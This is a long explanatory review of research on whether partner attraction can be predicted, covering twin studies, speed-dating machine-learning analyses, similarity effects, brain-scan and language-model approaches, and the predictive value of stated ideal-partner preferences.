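Liking how someone looks in a photograph is only part of choosing a partner. In *Is human mating adventitious or the result of lawful choice* (1993), Lykken and Tellegen used twins to study the choice itself. They had data on 74 mostly psychological variables for 738 couples, each made up of a middle-aged twin and their spouse. Identical twins make similar choices in many areas of life, so if people choose partners by stable personal criteria, identical twins should have similar criteria and end up with similar spouses.

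The spouses of identical twins were no more alike than that theory predicts for strangers. Close matches were no more common among them than among spouses paired at random, although more were expected. Data from more than 27,000 people supported this finding in 2011. Across 14 traits, including education, income, social attitudes and personality, identical twins' partners were no more alike than fraternal twins' partners. Genes do slightly influence some traits of the partner a person chooses. *Genetic determination of height-mediated mate choice* (Tenesa, Rawlik and colleagues, 2016) found that people's own genes accounted for 4.1% of the variation in their partners' height.

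Lykken and Tellegen also asked 547 of the twins what they thought of each other's clothes, furniture, holidays, jobs and spouses. Identical twins agreed about most of these more than fraternal twins did. But nearly 40% of each kind recalled disliking the other twin's choice of spouse at the time. It is hard to say whether 40% is high without knowing how many people in general dislike a sibling's spouse, but having the same genes did not make twins any less likely to dislike the choice.

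The spouses answered similar questions, and 30% of those who had married an identical twin reported disliking the other twin. Yet they had recently chosen someone who looked nearly the same as that twin and had a similar personality. They must have liked their spouse partly for something the other twin lacked, such as a shared history with them.

Lykken and Tellegen conclude that infatuation usually determines which of many possible partners a person chooses, and that it is "inherently random", much as a newly hatched gosling becomes attached to whatever it sees at the right moment. Their data don't establish that it is random, because identical twins may both want something in a partner that none of the 74 variables measures. Twins also meet different people, which makes their spouses less alike even if their tastes match. The results are good evidence that two people's measured traits do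 little to predict whether they will marry, but other information might predict it better.

### Agreement falls as people get to know each other

People who have just met agree to some extent about who is attractive. Eastwick and Hunt, in *Relational Mate Value* (2014), tested whether this agreement lasts. In nine small classes, 129 students rated their opposite-sex classmates in the second week of a semester and again in the fourteenth. They rated each classmate's attractiveness, using items such as "sexy" and "outgoing", and how satisfying they imagined a relationship with that person would be.

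A second study covered people who had known each other for longer, about three years on average. In it, 92 students and 252 of their opposite-sex acquaintances rated each other. Eastwick and Hunt then repeated the analysis without the 28 acquaintances who were the students' romantic partners. The table gives the target and pair-specific effects as percentages of the total variance, along with the beholder index calculated from them.

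| | 2 weeks | 14 weeks | About 3 years | About 3 years, no romantic partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Attractiveness** | | | | |
| Target effect | 22.3% | 17.6% | 5.9% | 9.6% |
| Pair-specific effect | 20.2% | 27.9% | 42.5% | 25.2% |
| Beholder index | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| **Expected satisfaction** | | | | |
| Target effect | 14.6% | 11.7% | 4.0% | 6.6% |
| Pair-specific effect | 28.2% | 34.1% | 70.9% | 47.1% |
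| Beholder index | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.95 | 0.88 |

After two weeks, shared and private opinions of attractiveness mattered about equally, much as Hönekopp found for photographs. After three years, the students' acquaintances hardly agreed about who was attractive or who would make a satisfying partner.

Eastwick and Hunt suggest that people judge each other by shared stereotypes when they first meet and later by behaviour, which each person interprets differently. One student may find a classmate's eager contributions to discussion endearing while another finds them annoying. Agreement about personality doesn't usually fall as people get to know each other, perhaps because both students can see that the classmate is outgoing even if only one of them likes it.

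The evidence for a decline within the semester is modest. The fall in target effects was statistically significant for attractiveness, status and popularity taken together, but not for the ratings of an imagined relationship. The rise in pair-specific effects was not significant for either group of ratings. The three-year figures come from different people, who chose the acquaintances who rated them. A widely disliked person can nominate the few people who like her, which would make the target effects look smaller than they are.

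The pair-specific figures may also include noise. Eastwick and Hunt separated error by splitting each questionnaire into two halves, but the students answered both halves in one sitting. If Ann was annoyed with Ben that day, she would rate him lower in both halves, and the difference would count as part of her particular opinion of him. This could inflate the private share at every stage, so it doesn't by itself explain why agreement was lower among people who had known each other longer.

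If agreement does fall, people who get to know each other slowly should pair up less strictly by looks. In line with this, *Leveling the playing field* (Hunt, Eastwick and Finkel, 2015) reports that couples who had known each other longer were less closely matched on attractiveness.

### Which data could predict private taste

Identical twins give a rough upper limit on how well background data can predict taste. They have the same genome, age, parents and childhood home, so a predictor that uses only such facts must make the same forecast for both. It can explain only what the twins have in common, so its R² cannot be higher than the correlation between them. For how typical someone's taste in faces is, the limit is between 0.2 and 0.35. For private taste itself, it is about 0.4 under the assumption above about people's consistency. Reaching either limit would require complete knowledge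 of how genes and upbringing shape taste, so a company that knows only a customer's age, sex and postcode would fall far short.

Background data may be more useful in a mixed population. *Facial attractiveness* notes that individual taste plays a larger role when the judges differ from each other, for example in ethnicity. Some of what looks like private taste in a mixed group may be shared by people of the same background, so demographic data could predict it. Psychology students in Vienna and twins in Australia are not good samples for measuring this.

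A person's own reactions reflect her private taste, whatever its source. In the Vienna study, a woman's two ratings of the same artwork, a week apart, correlated at 0.71 on average, while two different women's ratings correlated at about 0.2. Her earlier rating could explain about 50% of the variance in her later one, and another woman's rating could explain only 4%. But both of her ratings were of the same picture. To predict how much she will like a new picture, a system has to find patterns in her taste that carry over across pictures.

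Even a long record of Ann's reactions to photographs might show only which faces she tends to find attractive at first sight. It would contain nothing about how she and X get on, which is much of what matters later. After three years, the students' opinions of their acquaintances varied mostly in ways that other people did not share.

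## Predicting attraction before two people meet

To test whether anyone could predict how Ann and X will get on, researchers have to collect facts about both, let them meet, and then ask what each thought of the other. Joel and colleagues did this with the speed-daters described earlier. Their first sample was 163 undergraduates who attended one of seven events in 2005, and their second was 187 who attended one of eight in 2007. A week or two beforehand, each student spent half an hour on an online questionnaire about their personality, well-being, values, interest in casual sex, how secure they felt in close relationships, how warm and attractive they considered themselves, and what they wanted in a partner. The analysis used 182 measures from the first sample and 112 from the second.

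The students went on about twelve four-minute dates. After each one, they rated how much they liked the person, how sexually attracted they were to them, and how likely they were to say yes to them. Joel and colleagues averaged the three ratings into a score for romantic desire.

Pair-specific effects accounted for the largest share of the variance in these scores, at 31% to 36%, so there was substantial pair-specific desire to predict. Target effects accounted for 23% to 26%, rater effects for 12% to 14%, and noise for the remaining 27% to 32%. The beholder index was between 0.54 and 0.62, so private opinion slightly outweighed shared opinion after only four minutes.

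### What the questionnaires predicted

Joel and colleagues used random forests, which are collections of decision trees. A tree sorts the dates with a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the man scores above 6 on extraversion and then whether the woman wants an extraverted partner. Its forecast for a date is the average desire in the group where that date ends up. Each forest had 5,000 trees. Each tree was built from a different random sample of the data, and each of its questions was chosen from a random third of the measures. The trees therefore made different mistakes, and averaging their forecasts cancelled some of these out. The researchers scored the forecast for each date using only the trees built without it. This method doesn't require anyone to guess in advance which of a man's traits might matter to which kind of woman.

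The forests had to predict rater effects, target effects and pair-specific desire separately. The data for the first two had one row per student. The data for pair-specific desire had one row per date (958 in the first sample and 1,092 in the second), containing both the man's and the woman's answers.

The table shows how much variance the forests explained. The ranges cover models that kept different numbers of measures. The last column shows how well models trained on the 2005 students predicted the scores of the 2007 students.

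| Part of desire | Variance explained, 2005 | Variance explained, 2007 | Correlation, trained on 2005 and tested on 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater effect | 15% to 18% | 5% to 10% | 0.19 |
| Target effect | 20% to 22% | 18% to 27% | 0.26 |
| Pair-specific, men's desire for women | −4.6% to −0.2% | −3.1% to −1.4% | −0.06 |
| Pair-specific, women's desire for men | −1.7% to 1.3% | −2.7% | 0.02 |

Students who considered themselves attractive tended to be more popular, and people had some idea of how choosy they would be. But all their answers together didn't help predict who would particularly like whom. Most of the models built to predict this did slightly worse than guessing the average for every date.

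The questionnaires could apparently explain only 7% or 8% of the variance in desire, all of it from differences in how much people were generally desired and how much they tended to desire others. This estimate comes from multiplying each effect's share of the variance by the best score for predicting it.

The figures within each sample are probably too high, because the researchers used the same students to choose which measures to keep and to score the models. Joel and colleagues report that the models predicted 4% to 18% of the variance in rater effects and 7% to 27% in target effects. The low ends match the squares of 0.19 and 0.26, the correlations from the test on new students. R² is stricter than a squared correlation, and the reported errors imply an R² in that test of about zero for rater effects and about 2% for target effects. The models ranked the new students partly correctly,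 but their forecasts were too far from the average.

### Ratings made after the date

To test whether the method was the reason the forests had failed to predict pair-specific desire, Joel and colleagues gave them about 20 other ratings that the students had made straight after each date, such as how much chemistry they felt and how intelligent the other person seemed. The forests then explained 16% to 29% of pair-specific desire. Chemistry was the best predictor for both sexes.

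These percentages are inflated because the same person reported both the predictor and the outcome within the same two minutes. If Ann is in a good mood after meeting Ben, she may rate both chemistry and desire highly. "Chemistry" may also be little more than another word for desire. The check was also an easy test of the random forests, because a single post-date measure was enough to explain 17% of pair-specific desire in one model and 20% in another. A forest using the earlier questionnaires would have had to find combinations of the man's and woman's traits.

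Comparing the pair-specific scores of the two people on a date gives better evidence that these scores contain more than noise. Eastwick et al. (2007) found that if one speed-dater particularly desired another, the other tended to return the feeling, with a correlation of 0.14. One person's careless answers can't raise the other's score, so something must have affected both. If it affected both scores equally, it accounted for about 14% of the variance in each. It could have been a lasting fact about the two people, which a better questionnaire might have revealed, or something that happened during the date, such as a joke they both enjoyed.

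*Initial impressions of compatibility and mate value predict later dating* also found that these early feelings predicted later dating, so some of what the questionnaires missed was real.

### What a thousand dates could reveal

Joel and colleagues offer three explanations for the failure. Researchers may not have found the right measures yet, pair-specific desire may depend on many tiny effects, or it may arise from events nobody can foresee. They lean towards the last explanation and compare attraction to an earthquake rather than a chemical reaction. Their data rule out some, but not all, versions of the other two.

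Random forests can find interactions between two people's traits. When researchers simulated speed-dating data in which desire depended on such interactions, the forests predicted desire about as accurately as a regression that was given the correct interactions in advance. The forests also performed well when the researchers added irrelevant variables. If a few strong interactions had driven the real students' desire, the forests would probably have found them.

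Weak interactions are harder to find because a decision tree splits the data on one measure at a time, and the algorithm picks each split for the improvement it brings immediately. Suppose half of women prefer extraverted men and the other half prefer quiet ones. Extraverted men are then no more popular than quiet ones, and neither group of women likes men more overall. Splitting on the man's extraversion alone or the woman's preference alone doesn't improve the forecast, so a tree finds this pattern only if it happens to split on one and then the other. That happens often with ten measures to choose from but rarely with 362. The simulations are therefore evidence only that the method can find interactions as strong and as easy to pick out as the simulated ones.

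The test on new students is even weaker evidence about interactions than its correlations suggest. For each sex, the model trained on the 2005 sample kept only one measure after the unhelpful ones were discarded. A single fact about one of the two people can't predict pair-specific desire, because each person's pair-specific scores average roughly zero once the general effects are subtracted. The correlations of −0.06 and 0.02 therefore mean that the 2005 sample had yielded no promising interaction to test in 2007, not that one had failed to hold up. The models within each sample are better evidence, because some kept between 16 and 52 measures and still explained nothing.

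By a rough calculation, a test of one interaction chosen in advance, using the study's 958 dates, has an 80% chance of detecting it if it explains about 0.8% of the variance in pair-specific desire. But pairing each of 181 facts about the man with each of 181 about the woman gives 32,761 possible interactions. Searching through all of them requires a much stricter threshold to avoid false alarms, so an interaction would have to explain about 3.3% of the variance to have the same chance of being detected. Both percentages are probably too low, because they treat the dates as independent when the same 163 people supplied all of them.

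Thousands of tiny interactions could therefore have gone undetected. If 1,000 of them each explained 0.03% of the variance, together they would explain 30%. To find one of them by searching, researchers would need about 106,000 dates, or nearly 9,000 men and 9,000 women with twelve dates each. Joel and colleagues compare this to genetics, where researchers needed very large samples to find the many small effects of genes. Nobody has held speed-dating events on that scale, so this explanation remains possible. Even if it is correct, it would not help a company that has only a few thousand customers' reports of how their dates went.

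### What the students and the questions left out

The students were nearly all about 19 or 20 and attended the same university. As Joel and colleagues note, 20-year-olds probably prefer to date other 20-year-olds, and 40-year-olds other 40-year-olds. In a group of mixed ages, this preference would be a pair-specific effect, and people's ages alone could predict some of it. The same may be true of religion or class. The study tested the hard part of matching, which is finding the right person among people who are already much alike, but it is little evidence of how well a company could match people from a whole city.

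Self-reports also leave out much of what people notice on a date. The students described their own attractiveness, but the data included no photographs or recordings of anyone's voice or behavior. A photograph of X would probably help most in predicting the target effect, because people partly agree about looks. To predict Ann's particular reaction to his face, a model would also need data on her taste, such as her reactions to other faces.

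Some of the pair-specific score was noise too. Judging by how well the three statements agreed, its reliability was between 0.82 and 0.85, so a perfect predictor could not have explained more than about 85% of it. The true limit is probably lower, because a passing mood would have affected all three answers alike, as in Eastwick and Hunt's classroom study. Researchers can't measure this noise by repeating the date, because the two people would no longer be strangers.

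### Similarity

A researcher with a specific hypothesis doesn't have to search through 32,761 combinations. The most popular hypothesis is that people like others who resemble them. When researchers describe imaginary strangers on paper, people tend to prefer those whose personalities are like their own, but this preference is hard to find on real dates.

In *Perceived, not actual, similarity predicts initial attraction in a live romantic context* (2013), Tidwell, Eastwick and Finkel found that speed-daters were more attracted to dates they saw as similar to themselves, but not to dates who actually were similar. Luo and Zhang also studied speed-daters in *What leads to romantic attraction* (2009), and split their attraction into rater, target and pair-specific parts. Joel and colleagues cite both studies as evidence that actual similarity hardly matters at first meeting.

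Researchers can easily mistake a trait's general appeal for an effect of similarity. Suppose most daters are outgoing and everyone prefers outgoing people. A shy man then differs from most of the women he meets, and he also gets low ratings. Across all the dates, people are on average more attracted to those whose extraversion is close to their own, although nobody cares about similarity. Researchers can correct for the general appeal of each trait, but a simple correction still fails if that appeal rises with the trait and then levels off.

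Humberg, Gerlach and colleagues (2023), in *Is (Actual or Perceptual) Personality Similarity Associated With Attraction*, used a method that avoids both mistakes. They invited 397 single people in Münster, mostly students, to speed-dating events, each with about five men and five women. The participants had 940 three-minute dates in total. For each of the Big Five personality traits, the researchers modelled attraction as a curved surface over the woman's score and the man's score. If similarity matters, the surface should have a ridge along the line where the two scores are equal.

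They found no such ridge for any of the five traits. The study had a 97% chance of detecting a similarity effect that explained 4% of the variance in attraction, though it could have missed a much weaker one. It did find that both sexes preferred more extraverted dates, and that women preferred men who described themselves as more conscientious and less neurotic. These general effects concern who is popular, which the questionnaires in Joel and colleagues' study could also predict.

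Humberg and colleagues repeated the analysis using each person's impression of the date's personality instead of the date's self-description, and still found no effect of similarity. This seems to conflict with Tidwell and colleagues' result for perceived similarity. But people in Münster rated the dates they liked as more open, agreeable, conscientious and extraverted, and less neurotic. Someone who thinks well of both herself and her date will give the two of them similar scores. Liking can therefore make a date seem similar, so perceived similarity is poor evidence that anyone could have predicted the liking.

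### Why couples resemble each other

Couples tend to be alike, even though similarity has little effect on attraction on a first date. *Partners in Health*, which used surveys in the United States and England, reports correlations between partners of about 0.5 for drinking, 0.25 to 0.33 for smoking and a little over 0.2 for body mass index. Tenesa and colleagues found a correlation of 0.26 for height among 13,068 British couples. According to the research that Humberg and colleagues cite, partners clearly resemble each other in attitudes, religiosity and looks, but much less in personality.

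Competition for popular people can make couples alike even if nobody prefers similar people. If three men and three women all agree on how everyone ranks in attractiveness, the top-ranked man and woman might pair off first, then the next two, then the last two. The partners' ranks would correlate perfectly, even though every woman would have preferred the same man on a speed date. This resemblance would come from target effects alone, with no pair-specific effects.

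People also mostly meet others who live, study and work in the same places. *Non-random mating patterns within and across education and mental and somatic health* looked at the medical records of all 187,926 Norwegians who first became parents between 2016 and 2020. Five to ten years before the birth, when many of them had presumably not yet met, future partners resembled each other slightly in mental health, with a typical correlation of 0.14. Adjusting for school grades or education reduced the resemblance in health by 30% to 40%. Some may have ended up with partners of similar health because they chose, or just met, people with a similar education.

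The correlation for mental health was higher in established couples, at 0.25, which suggests that partners also grow more alike. But some of the resemblance must have been there when they met, because living together can't change anyone's genes, and partners' genetic scores correlated at 0.14 for education and 0.07 for height in *Genetic similarity between relatives*.

Sjaarda and Kutalik (2023), in *Partner choice, confounding and trait convergence all contribute to phenotypic partner similarity*, tried to separate these causes in 51,664 British couples. They used genetic variants as stand-ins for traits because people have them from conception, before they meet a partner. They found evidence of partner choice for 64 of 118 traits, but for 40 of those 64, partners were more alike than choice could explain. Household income alone accounted for about 30% of the correlations between partners.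 Even the similarity they attribute to choice doesn't show that people prefer partners like themselves, because competition for tall or educated partners would also make couples alike.

Similarity may also start to matter after the first few minutes. Two people can enjoy a short date without discovering that one wants to live abroad and the other to stay near her parents. If such couples separate sooner, the couples who remain will be more alike than the pairs who felt attracted at first. None of the speed-dating studies above can rule this out.

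The resemblance between partners is too weak to predict who a person's partner will be. The correlation between partners' heights is 0.26, so a woman's height explains only 7% of the variation in her partner's height. A woman one standard deviation taller than the average woman has a partner who is, on average, only about a quarter of a standard deviation taller than the average man. A dating site could use such patterns to rule out some unlikely matches, but thousands of men would still be left.

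### Later attempts with other data

Since 2017, researchers have tried following people for longer and using data other than questionnaires. *A Critical Review of the Literature* describes a study in which Eastwick and colleagues followed 208 single people for seven months. The participants reported on 1,065 people they might have dated, and the researchers again used random forests. Few facts about the participants themselves predicted their romantic interest. Their answers about the particular person predicted it better, but they gave these answers after they already knew that person. Because participants mostly reported on different people, the study also can't show whether someone they liked was popular with everyone.

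In *Machine learning meets partner matching*, a person's own traits explained about a third of the variance in the later quality of their relationship, while the partner's traits and the similarity between the two added nothing. This would happen if some people tend to be content with any partner. The paper notes that the sample may have been too small to detect minor additional effects of similarity, so compatibility could still play a weak role.

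The boldest claim of success comes from a brain-scan study, *Brain Knows Who Is on the Same Wavelength* (2021). Kajimura, Ito and Izuma argue that questionnaires record how people usually behave, while a date with a stranger is an unusual situation. They scanned 42 young adults in Japan for ten minutes while they rested and looked at a cross. Several days later, each participant had a three-minute date with everyone of the opposite sex, then chose at least half of them to talk to again. Of the 440 pairs, the researchers called 158 compatible because both people chose each other.

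For each scan, the researchers measured how closely the activity of 116 brain regions rose and fell together, which gave 6,670 connections per person. They then used the differences between two people's connections to predict whether the pair was compatible. In two of the four frequency bands they tested, the predictions were right about 5 percentage points more often than chance, which they estimated by shuffling the labels. Calling every pair incompatible would be right 64% of the time, which may be a harder baseline to beat.

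A result five points above chance would be interesting if it came from pair-specific effects, but the study doesn't separate these from popularity. Two popular people are more likely to choose each other even without any particular attraction between them. Kajimura and colleagues also split the data by pair rather than by person, so almost everyone in a test pair also appeared in many training pairs. The model may therefore have learned to identify popular people from their scans. Testing it on people absent from the training data, after subtracting rater and target effects, would show whether it can predict pair-specific attraction.

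Neurocritic (2021), in *the rs fc fmri law of attraction*, objects that the same method had trouble telling whether two scans came from one person or two, and was wrong about 35% of the time even in the frequency bands where it worked. If a scan identifies a person so unreliably, it is unlikely to reveal much about how she will react to a stranger. Kyoto Institute of Technology (2021), Kajimura's university, described the accuracy as limited and called for more work on whether the result can be reproduced. *Predicting conversational satisfaction of face-to-face conversation through interpersonal similarity* reports that a similar method predicted how satisfying strangers found a conversation, but this is a different outcome, so the study isn't a replication of the dating result.

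*Researchers predict romantic attraction using brain signals and AI* (Hedrih, 2025) describes an Israeli experiment in which Dor Zazon and Nir Nissim showed each of 61 students 200 photographs and recorded the electrical activity of their brains. From these recordings, a model predicted with 71.3% accuracy whether the student would call the person attractive. But the student had already seen the face, so the model was detecting a reaction that had begun, which is a different task from predicting attraction beforehand. The results also don't show whether the model detected individual taste, since a face that everyone likes would also produce a strong response. The model did better with picky students, but someone who rejects nearly everyone is easy to predict without any recording.

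Language models offer a new way to use the old kind of data. In *Love First, Know Later* (2025), two copies of a model each play one person from a written profile and hold a simulated speed date. After being shown ten real pairs as examples, a model prompted to act as a relationship psychologist reads the conversation and rates the pair's compatibility from 0 to 10. The simulated conversation adds no facts about Ann or X beyond those in their profiles. It could still help if the model has learned in training how people like them tend to get on, because researchers would then not need 100,000 dates to find out which combinations of traits matter.

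However, the prompt tells the psychologist to apply the theory that similarity attracts and to consider shared interests and values. A model that follows these instructions may rate similar people as more compatible, although similarity in personality made no detectable difference on the real dates in Münster.

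## What people say they want in a partner and whom they like

An assistant could also ask Ann what she wants in a partner. Researchers call such answers ideal-partner preferences and usually collect them as ratings of how desirable a person finds various traits. To test whether Ann's answers predict whom she will like, they also need to know particular people's traits and how much she likes each person. If she says she wants someone kind and then likes kind people, this is weak evidence that her answer helps predict whom she will like, because people who never mentioned kindness may like kind people just as much.

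### Two ways to test a stated preference

The level metric takes one trait at a time and measures whether it raises liking more in people who say they want it. Researchers fit this equation:

liking = a + b × ideal + c × trait + d × (ideal × trait)

Here c is how much liking rises with the trait for a person with average ideals. The level metric, d, is how much that effect grows with people's stated desire for the trait. If sporty partners are just as popular with people who don't care about sport as with people who asked for a sporty partner, d is zero.

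The pattern metric uses all the traits together. Researchers correlate a person's ideals with their partner's traits, then check whether people with higher correlations like their partners more. Nearly everyone wants certain traits, which complicates this test, as a small example with ratings from 1 to 11 shows.

| | Kind | Funny | Sporty | Religious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average ideal | 10 | 9 | 6 | 5 |
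| Ann's ideal | 10 | 9 | 7 | 4 |
| Average partner | 9 | 8 | 6 | 5 |
| X | 9 | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| Y | 9 | 8 | 7 | 4 |

Ann wants a partner who is slightly sportier and less religious than most people want. X is less sporty and more religious than average, yet his traits correlate with her ideals at 0.76 because he is kind and funny, which she also wants. Y suits her much better and scores 0.99. People with kind and funny partners tend to get high scores and to be happy with those partners, so the raw scores could predict satisfaction even if researchers shuffled everyone's ideals at random.

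The corrected pattern metric subtracts the average from each rating before calculating the correlation. Ann's ideals become 0, 0, +1 and −1, X's traits become 0, 0, −1 and +1, and Y's become 0, 0, +1 and −1. Ann's ideals now have a correlation of −1 with X's traits and +1 with Y's.

This correction can remove a published result. Eastwick, Finkel and Simpson (2019), in *Best Practices for Testing the Predictive Validity of Ideal Partner Preference-Matching*, reanalyzed a study in which two of them had recorded single people's ideals and followed up 27 months later. Among participants who had found a partner, the average correlation between the raw pattern metric and how the relationship was going was 0.19 before the correction and −0.04 after it.

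### Profiles, dates and a stranger's list

In 2008 Eastwick and Finkel compared what student speed-daters said they wanted in a partner with whom they liked. Before the dates, men put more weight on looks than women did, and women put more weight on earning prospects. The researchers found no such difference on the dates, and the students' stated preferences did not predict which traits would attract them. A 2014 meta-analysis by Eastwick and others also found that when people judged someone they had met, looks mattered about as much to men as to women, and the same was true of earning prospects.

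Stated preferences predict whom people like better when they judge profiles or photographs than when they meet in person. In the studies that Eastwick, Finkel and Simpson reviewed, the level metric had good support when people had only seen a profile, but generally none once they had met the person. Ann's answers may therefore help a dating site predict whose profile she will open, but not whom she will like when they meet.

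Sparks, Daly and colleagues (2020), in *Negligible evidence that people desire partners who uniquely fit their ideals*, tested whether people's own ideals predict whom they desire better than a stranger's ideals do. According to UC Davis' *Do We Know What We Want in a Romantic Partner?*, more than 700 people named the three traits they most wanted in a partner, then reported how much they desired people they knew, including blind dates, partners and friends. They felt more desire for people who had those traits, but another participant's list predicted their desire just as well as their own. Eastwick compares this to letting a stranger order for you in a restaurant and being just as likely to enjoy the meal.

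The stranger's list serves as a baseline here, as the average answer does elsewhere. But a list of three traits is a coarse measure. If most people choose from the same widely liked qualities, such as being funny or intelligent, swapping two people's lists changes little, and a study of 700 people could easily miss a small benefit from using each person's own list.

### Ideals in 43 countries

The largest test is *A Worldwide Test of the Predictive Validity of Ideal Partner Preference Matching* (Eastwick, Sparks and colleagues, 2024; in print January 2025). It is a registered report, meaning reviewers approved the design and analysis before the researchers collected any data. The researchers surveyed 10,358 people in 43 countries and 22 languages.

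Participants rated how desirable 35 traits were in an ideal partner, then rated one real person on the same traits. People in a relationship rated their partner, and single people rated the person they would most like to be with. Participants also gave an overall evaluation of this person by rating their romantic interest in the person and how much they relied on them. The table gives each measure's effect on this overall evaluation as β, the number of standard deviations by which the evaluation rises when the measure rises by one standard deviation.

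| Measure | β |
|---|---|
| Raw pattern metric | 0.37 |
| Match with what people in general want | 0.37 |
| Corrected pattern metric | 0.19 |
| Corrected pattern metric, allowing for the general match | 0.11 |
| Level metric, average of 35 traits | 0.04 |

People's own ideals predicted their feelings about a partner, but how well the partner matched what everyone wants mattered about three times as much. The corrected effect fell from 0.19 to 0.11 because the correction does not remove everything people's ideals have in common. The published figures imply that the corrected and general scores still correlate at about 0.25.

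The level metric was largest for religiosity, at 0.13, and close to zero for warmth and attractiveness. Almost everyone prefers a warm partner to a cold one, so Ann's request for warmth adds little to what an assistant could have assumed. People disagree about whether religiosity is desirable. Its average effect on liking was only 0.04, so the effect is roughly 0.04 + 0.13 = 0.17 for people whose desire for a religious partner is one standard deviation above average, and roughly −0.09 for those one standard deviation below. An assistant could therefore learn by asking Ann whether religiosity counts for or against someone.

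The same participants supplied the ideals, the trait ratings and the evaluations, which probably inflates the effects. Someone in love may see a partner as closer to her ideal than he is, or adjust her ideal to fit him. Eastwick and colleagues cautiously guess that the corrected effect might fall to about 0.10 if partners described their own traits.

They also ran a study in the United States in which people stated their ideals about three and a half months before rating anyone. Among the 189 who had started a relationship in between, the corrected pattern effect was 0.24. Among the 687 who were still single, it was 0.01, so their earlier ideals did not predict how strongly they felt about the person they most desired. The researchers suggest that rejection may have changed the single people's ideals, or that people interpret a desired partner's traits to fit their ideals only when they have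 recently been reminded of them. The result for new couples is encouraging for an assistant that records ideals in advance, but the estimate is uncertain by about 0.14 either way and still relies on people's own descriptions of their partners.

### What the effects mean for one user

How well a person matches what people in general want in a partner explains about 14% of the variance in how others evaluate that person. Adding how well the person matches the evaluator's own ideals raises this by about one percentage point.

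Suppose an assistant has to pick which of two candidates Ann will like more. If the differences between participants also apply to the candidates one person might meet, and the scores follow bell curves, it would choose correctly about 62.1% of the time using only how well each candidate matches the general ideal. Adding Ann's own ideals would raise this to 62.5%. If both candidates matched the general ideal equally well, the assistant would choose correctly about 54% of the time using her own ideals. Even these figures assume that the assistant knows how Ann would rate each candidate's traits, which it could not know before she met them.

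Single traits are even less useful. The average trait had an effect of 0.27 on liking. With a level metric of 0.04, the effect is about 0.31 for someone who wants the trait one standard deviation more than average and 0.23 for someone who wants it one standard deviation less. These two people would usually favour the same candidate. An interaction of this size explains about 0.16% of the variance, far too little for the random forests in the speed-dating study to have detected. Eastwick and colleagues calculate that a study would need 4,475 people for an 80% chance of detecting it.

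They also estimate that the corrected pattern metric could explain 2% to 4% of the pair-specific part of people's feelings. Their main analysis could not measure this share directly because each participant rated a different partner or desired person, which mixes target effects with pair-specific effects.

Part of the problem may be that people differ less in what attracts them than their descriptions suggest. Each participant also rated three other people they knew, so the researchers could estimate how much the effect of a trait varied from person to person. For the average trait, this variation accounted for only 3.1% of the variance in evaluations. Even if a participant could report exactly how much ambition matters to her, her answer would explain little about whom she likes.

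### Where people misjudge their own preferences

A revealed preference for a trait is how strongly that trait predicts liking, regardless of what people say they want. In the 43-country study, heterosexual men and women differed in their stated preferences, but their revealed preferences were nearly identical.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Attractiveness: stated desirability, 1 to 11 | 8.73 | 8.35 |
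| Attractiveness: effect on liking (β) | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Earning potential: stated desirability, 1 to 11 | 7.50 | 8.74 |
| Earning potential: effect on liking (β) | 0.27 | 0.28 |

Eastwick and colleagues ranked the 35 traits by how desirable people said each one was (stated preferences) and again by how strongly each one predicted liking (revealed preferences). Both sexes underestimated the importance of looks. The three traits to do with looks ranked on average about 13 places higher in women's revealed preferences than in their stated ones, and about six places higher in men's. Women overestimated the importance of earning potential by about four places, while men underestimated it by about four.

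Across the whole sample, being a good lover ranked 12th among stated preferences and first among revealed ones. Smelling good rose from 15th to fourth, while being a good listener fell from fifth to 14th.

These rankings don't prove that people are wrong about what they need. Someone may call her partner a good lover because she adores him, which would raise the trait's revealed rank. A trait can also be essential but predict little if it varies little: if nearly everyone has chosen a partner who listens well, the few differences in listening can't explain much of how people feel about their partners.

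### People who never reach the date

The same issue, which statisticians call restricted range, affects the speed-dating studies. Suppose Ann's liking for a man rises steeply as his reliability goes from 1 to 4 on an 11-point scale and then levels off. If every man at the event scores above 4, reliability will seem not to matter to her, although she would have rejected a man who scored 2.

Norman Li and colleagues argued in 2013 that stated preferences matter most for deciding whom to avoid early on. They held online chats and speed dates in which some of the people were low in social status or physical attractiveness. In these settings, men gave more weight to looks than women did, and women gave more weight to status. People who said they valued either trait also gave it more weight in their choices.

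Eastwick, Finkel and Simpson reply that studies using many different methods, not just speed-dating, have found no link between stated and revealed preferences after people meet. The later 43-country study also found no sex difference in revealed preferences. But this result doesn't fully answer Li, because the researchers calculated those preferences only from ratings of current partners and people whom participants already desired, so the data included hardly anyone a participant would have rejected at once. Stated preferences may therefore help predict whom Ann will turn down but be of little use in predicting whom she will like among the rest.

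### The partners people later find

Lorne Campbell and colleagues reported in 2016 that single people later formed relationships with partners who resembled the ideals they had stated. The researchers recorded the ideals first, so people could not have invented them afterwards to fit their partners. The 43-country study also found that how strongly people desired a trait correlated at 0.33 on average with how much of it they saw in their partner or the person they desired.

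Eastwick, Finkel and Simpson object that such correlations can arise even if people never use their ideals to choose between individuals. An attractive woman may value attractiveness because she has it, and may have an attractive partner because attractive men compete successfully for her. Someone at university may come to value education because everyone around her is educated, and then date one of them without considering his education.

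When participants rate their own partners, their general view of people can also produce a correlation between the traits they want and the traits they report. Among 350 speed-daters, those who wanted a trait more tended to see more of it in everyone they met, with a correlation of about 0.16. This explanation does not apply to Campbell's results, which the critics attribute to the other possibilities.

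A correlation can be useful to an assistant whatever its cause. If Ann wants an educated partner, the assistant can predict that she will probably end up with one. But it can't use the correlation to predict which of two educated men she will prefer. The critics propose comparing the person each participant chose with someone the participant could have dated but didn't. If the chosen person fits the participant's ideals better, this would be evidence that ideals guide the choice.

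### Simulated couples

Daniel Conroy-Beam argues that researchers get poor predictions partly because they misunderstand how preferences combine. His *Couple Simulation* (2021) introduced a way to test theories of partner choice by trying to recreate real couples on a computer. In *What is a Mate Preference?* (2022), Conroy-Beam, Walter and Duarte applied the method to two samples of heterosexual American couples.

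The program creates a simulated agent for each person, with that person's ideals and traits. Each agent scores every possible partner and divides its attention among them according to the scores. It then shifts its attention towards agents who return it. After 100 rounds, two agents become a couple if each is the other's main interest. The researchers count how many of the real couples the simulation reproduces.

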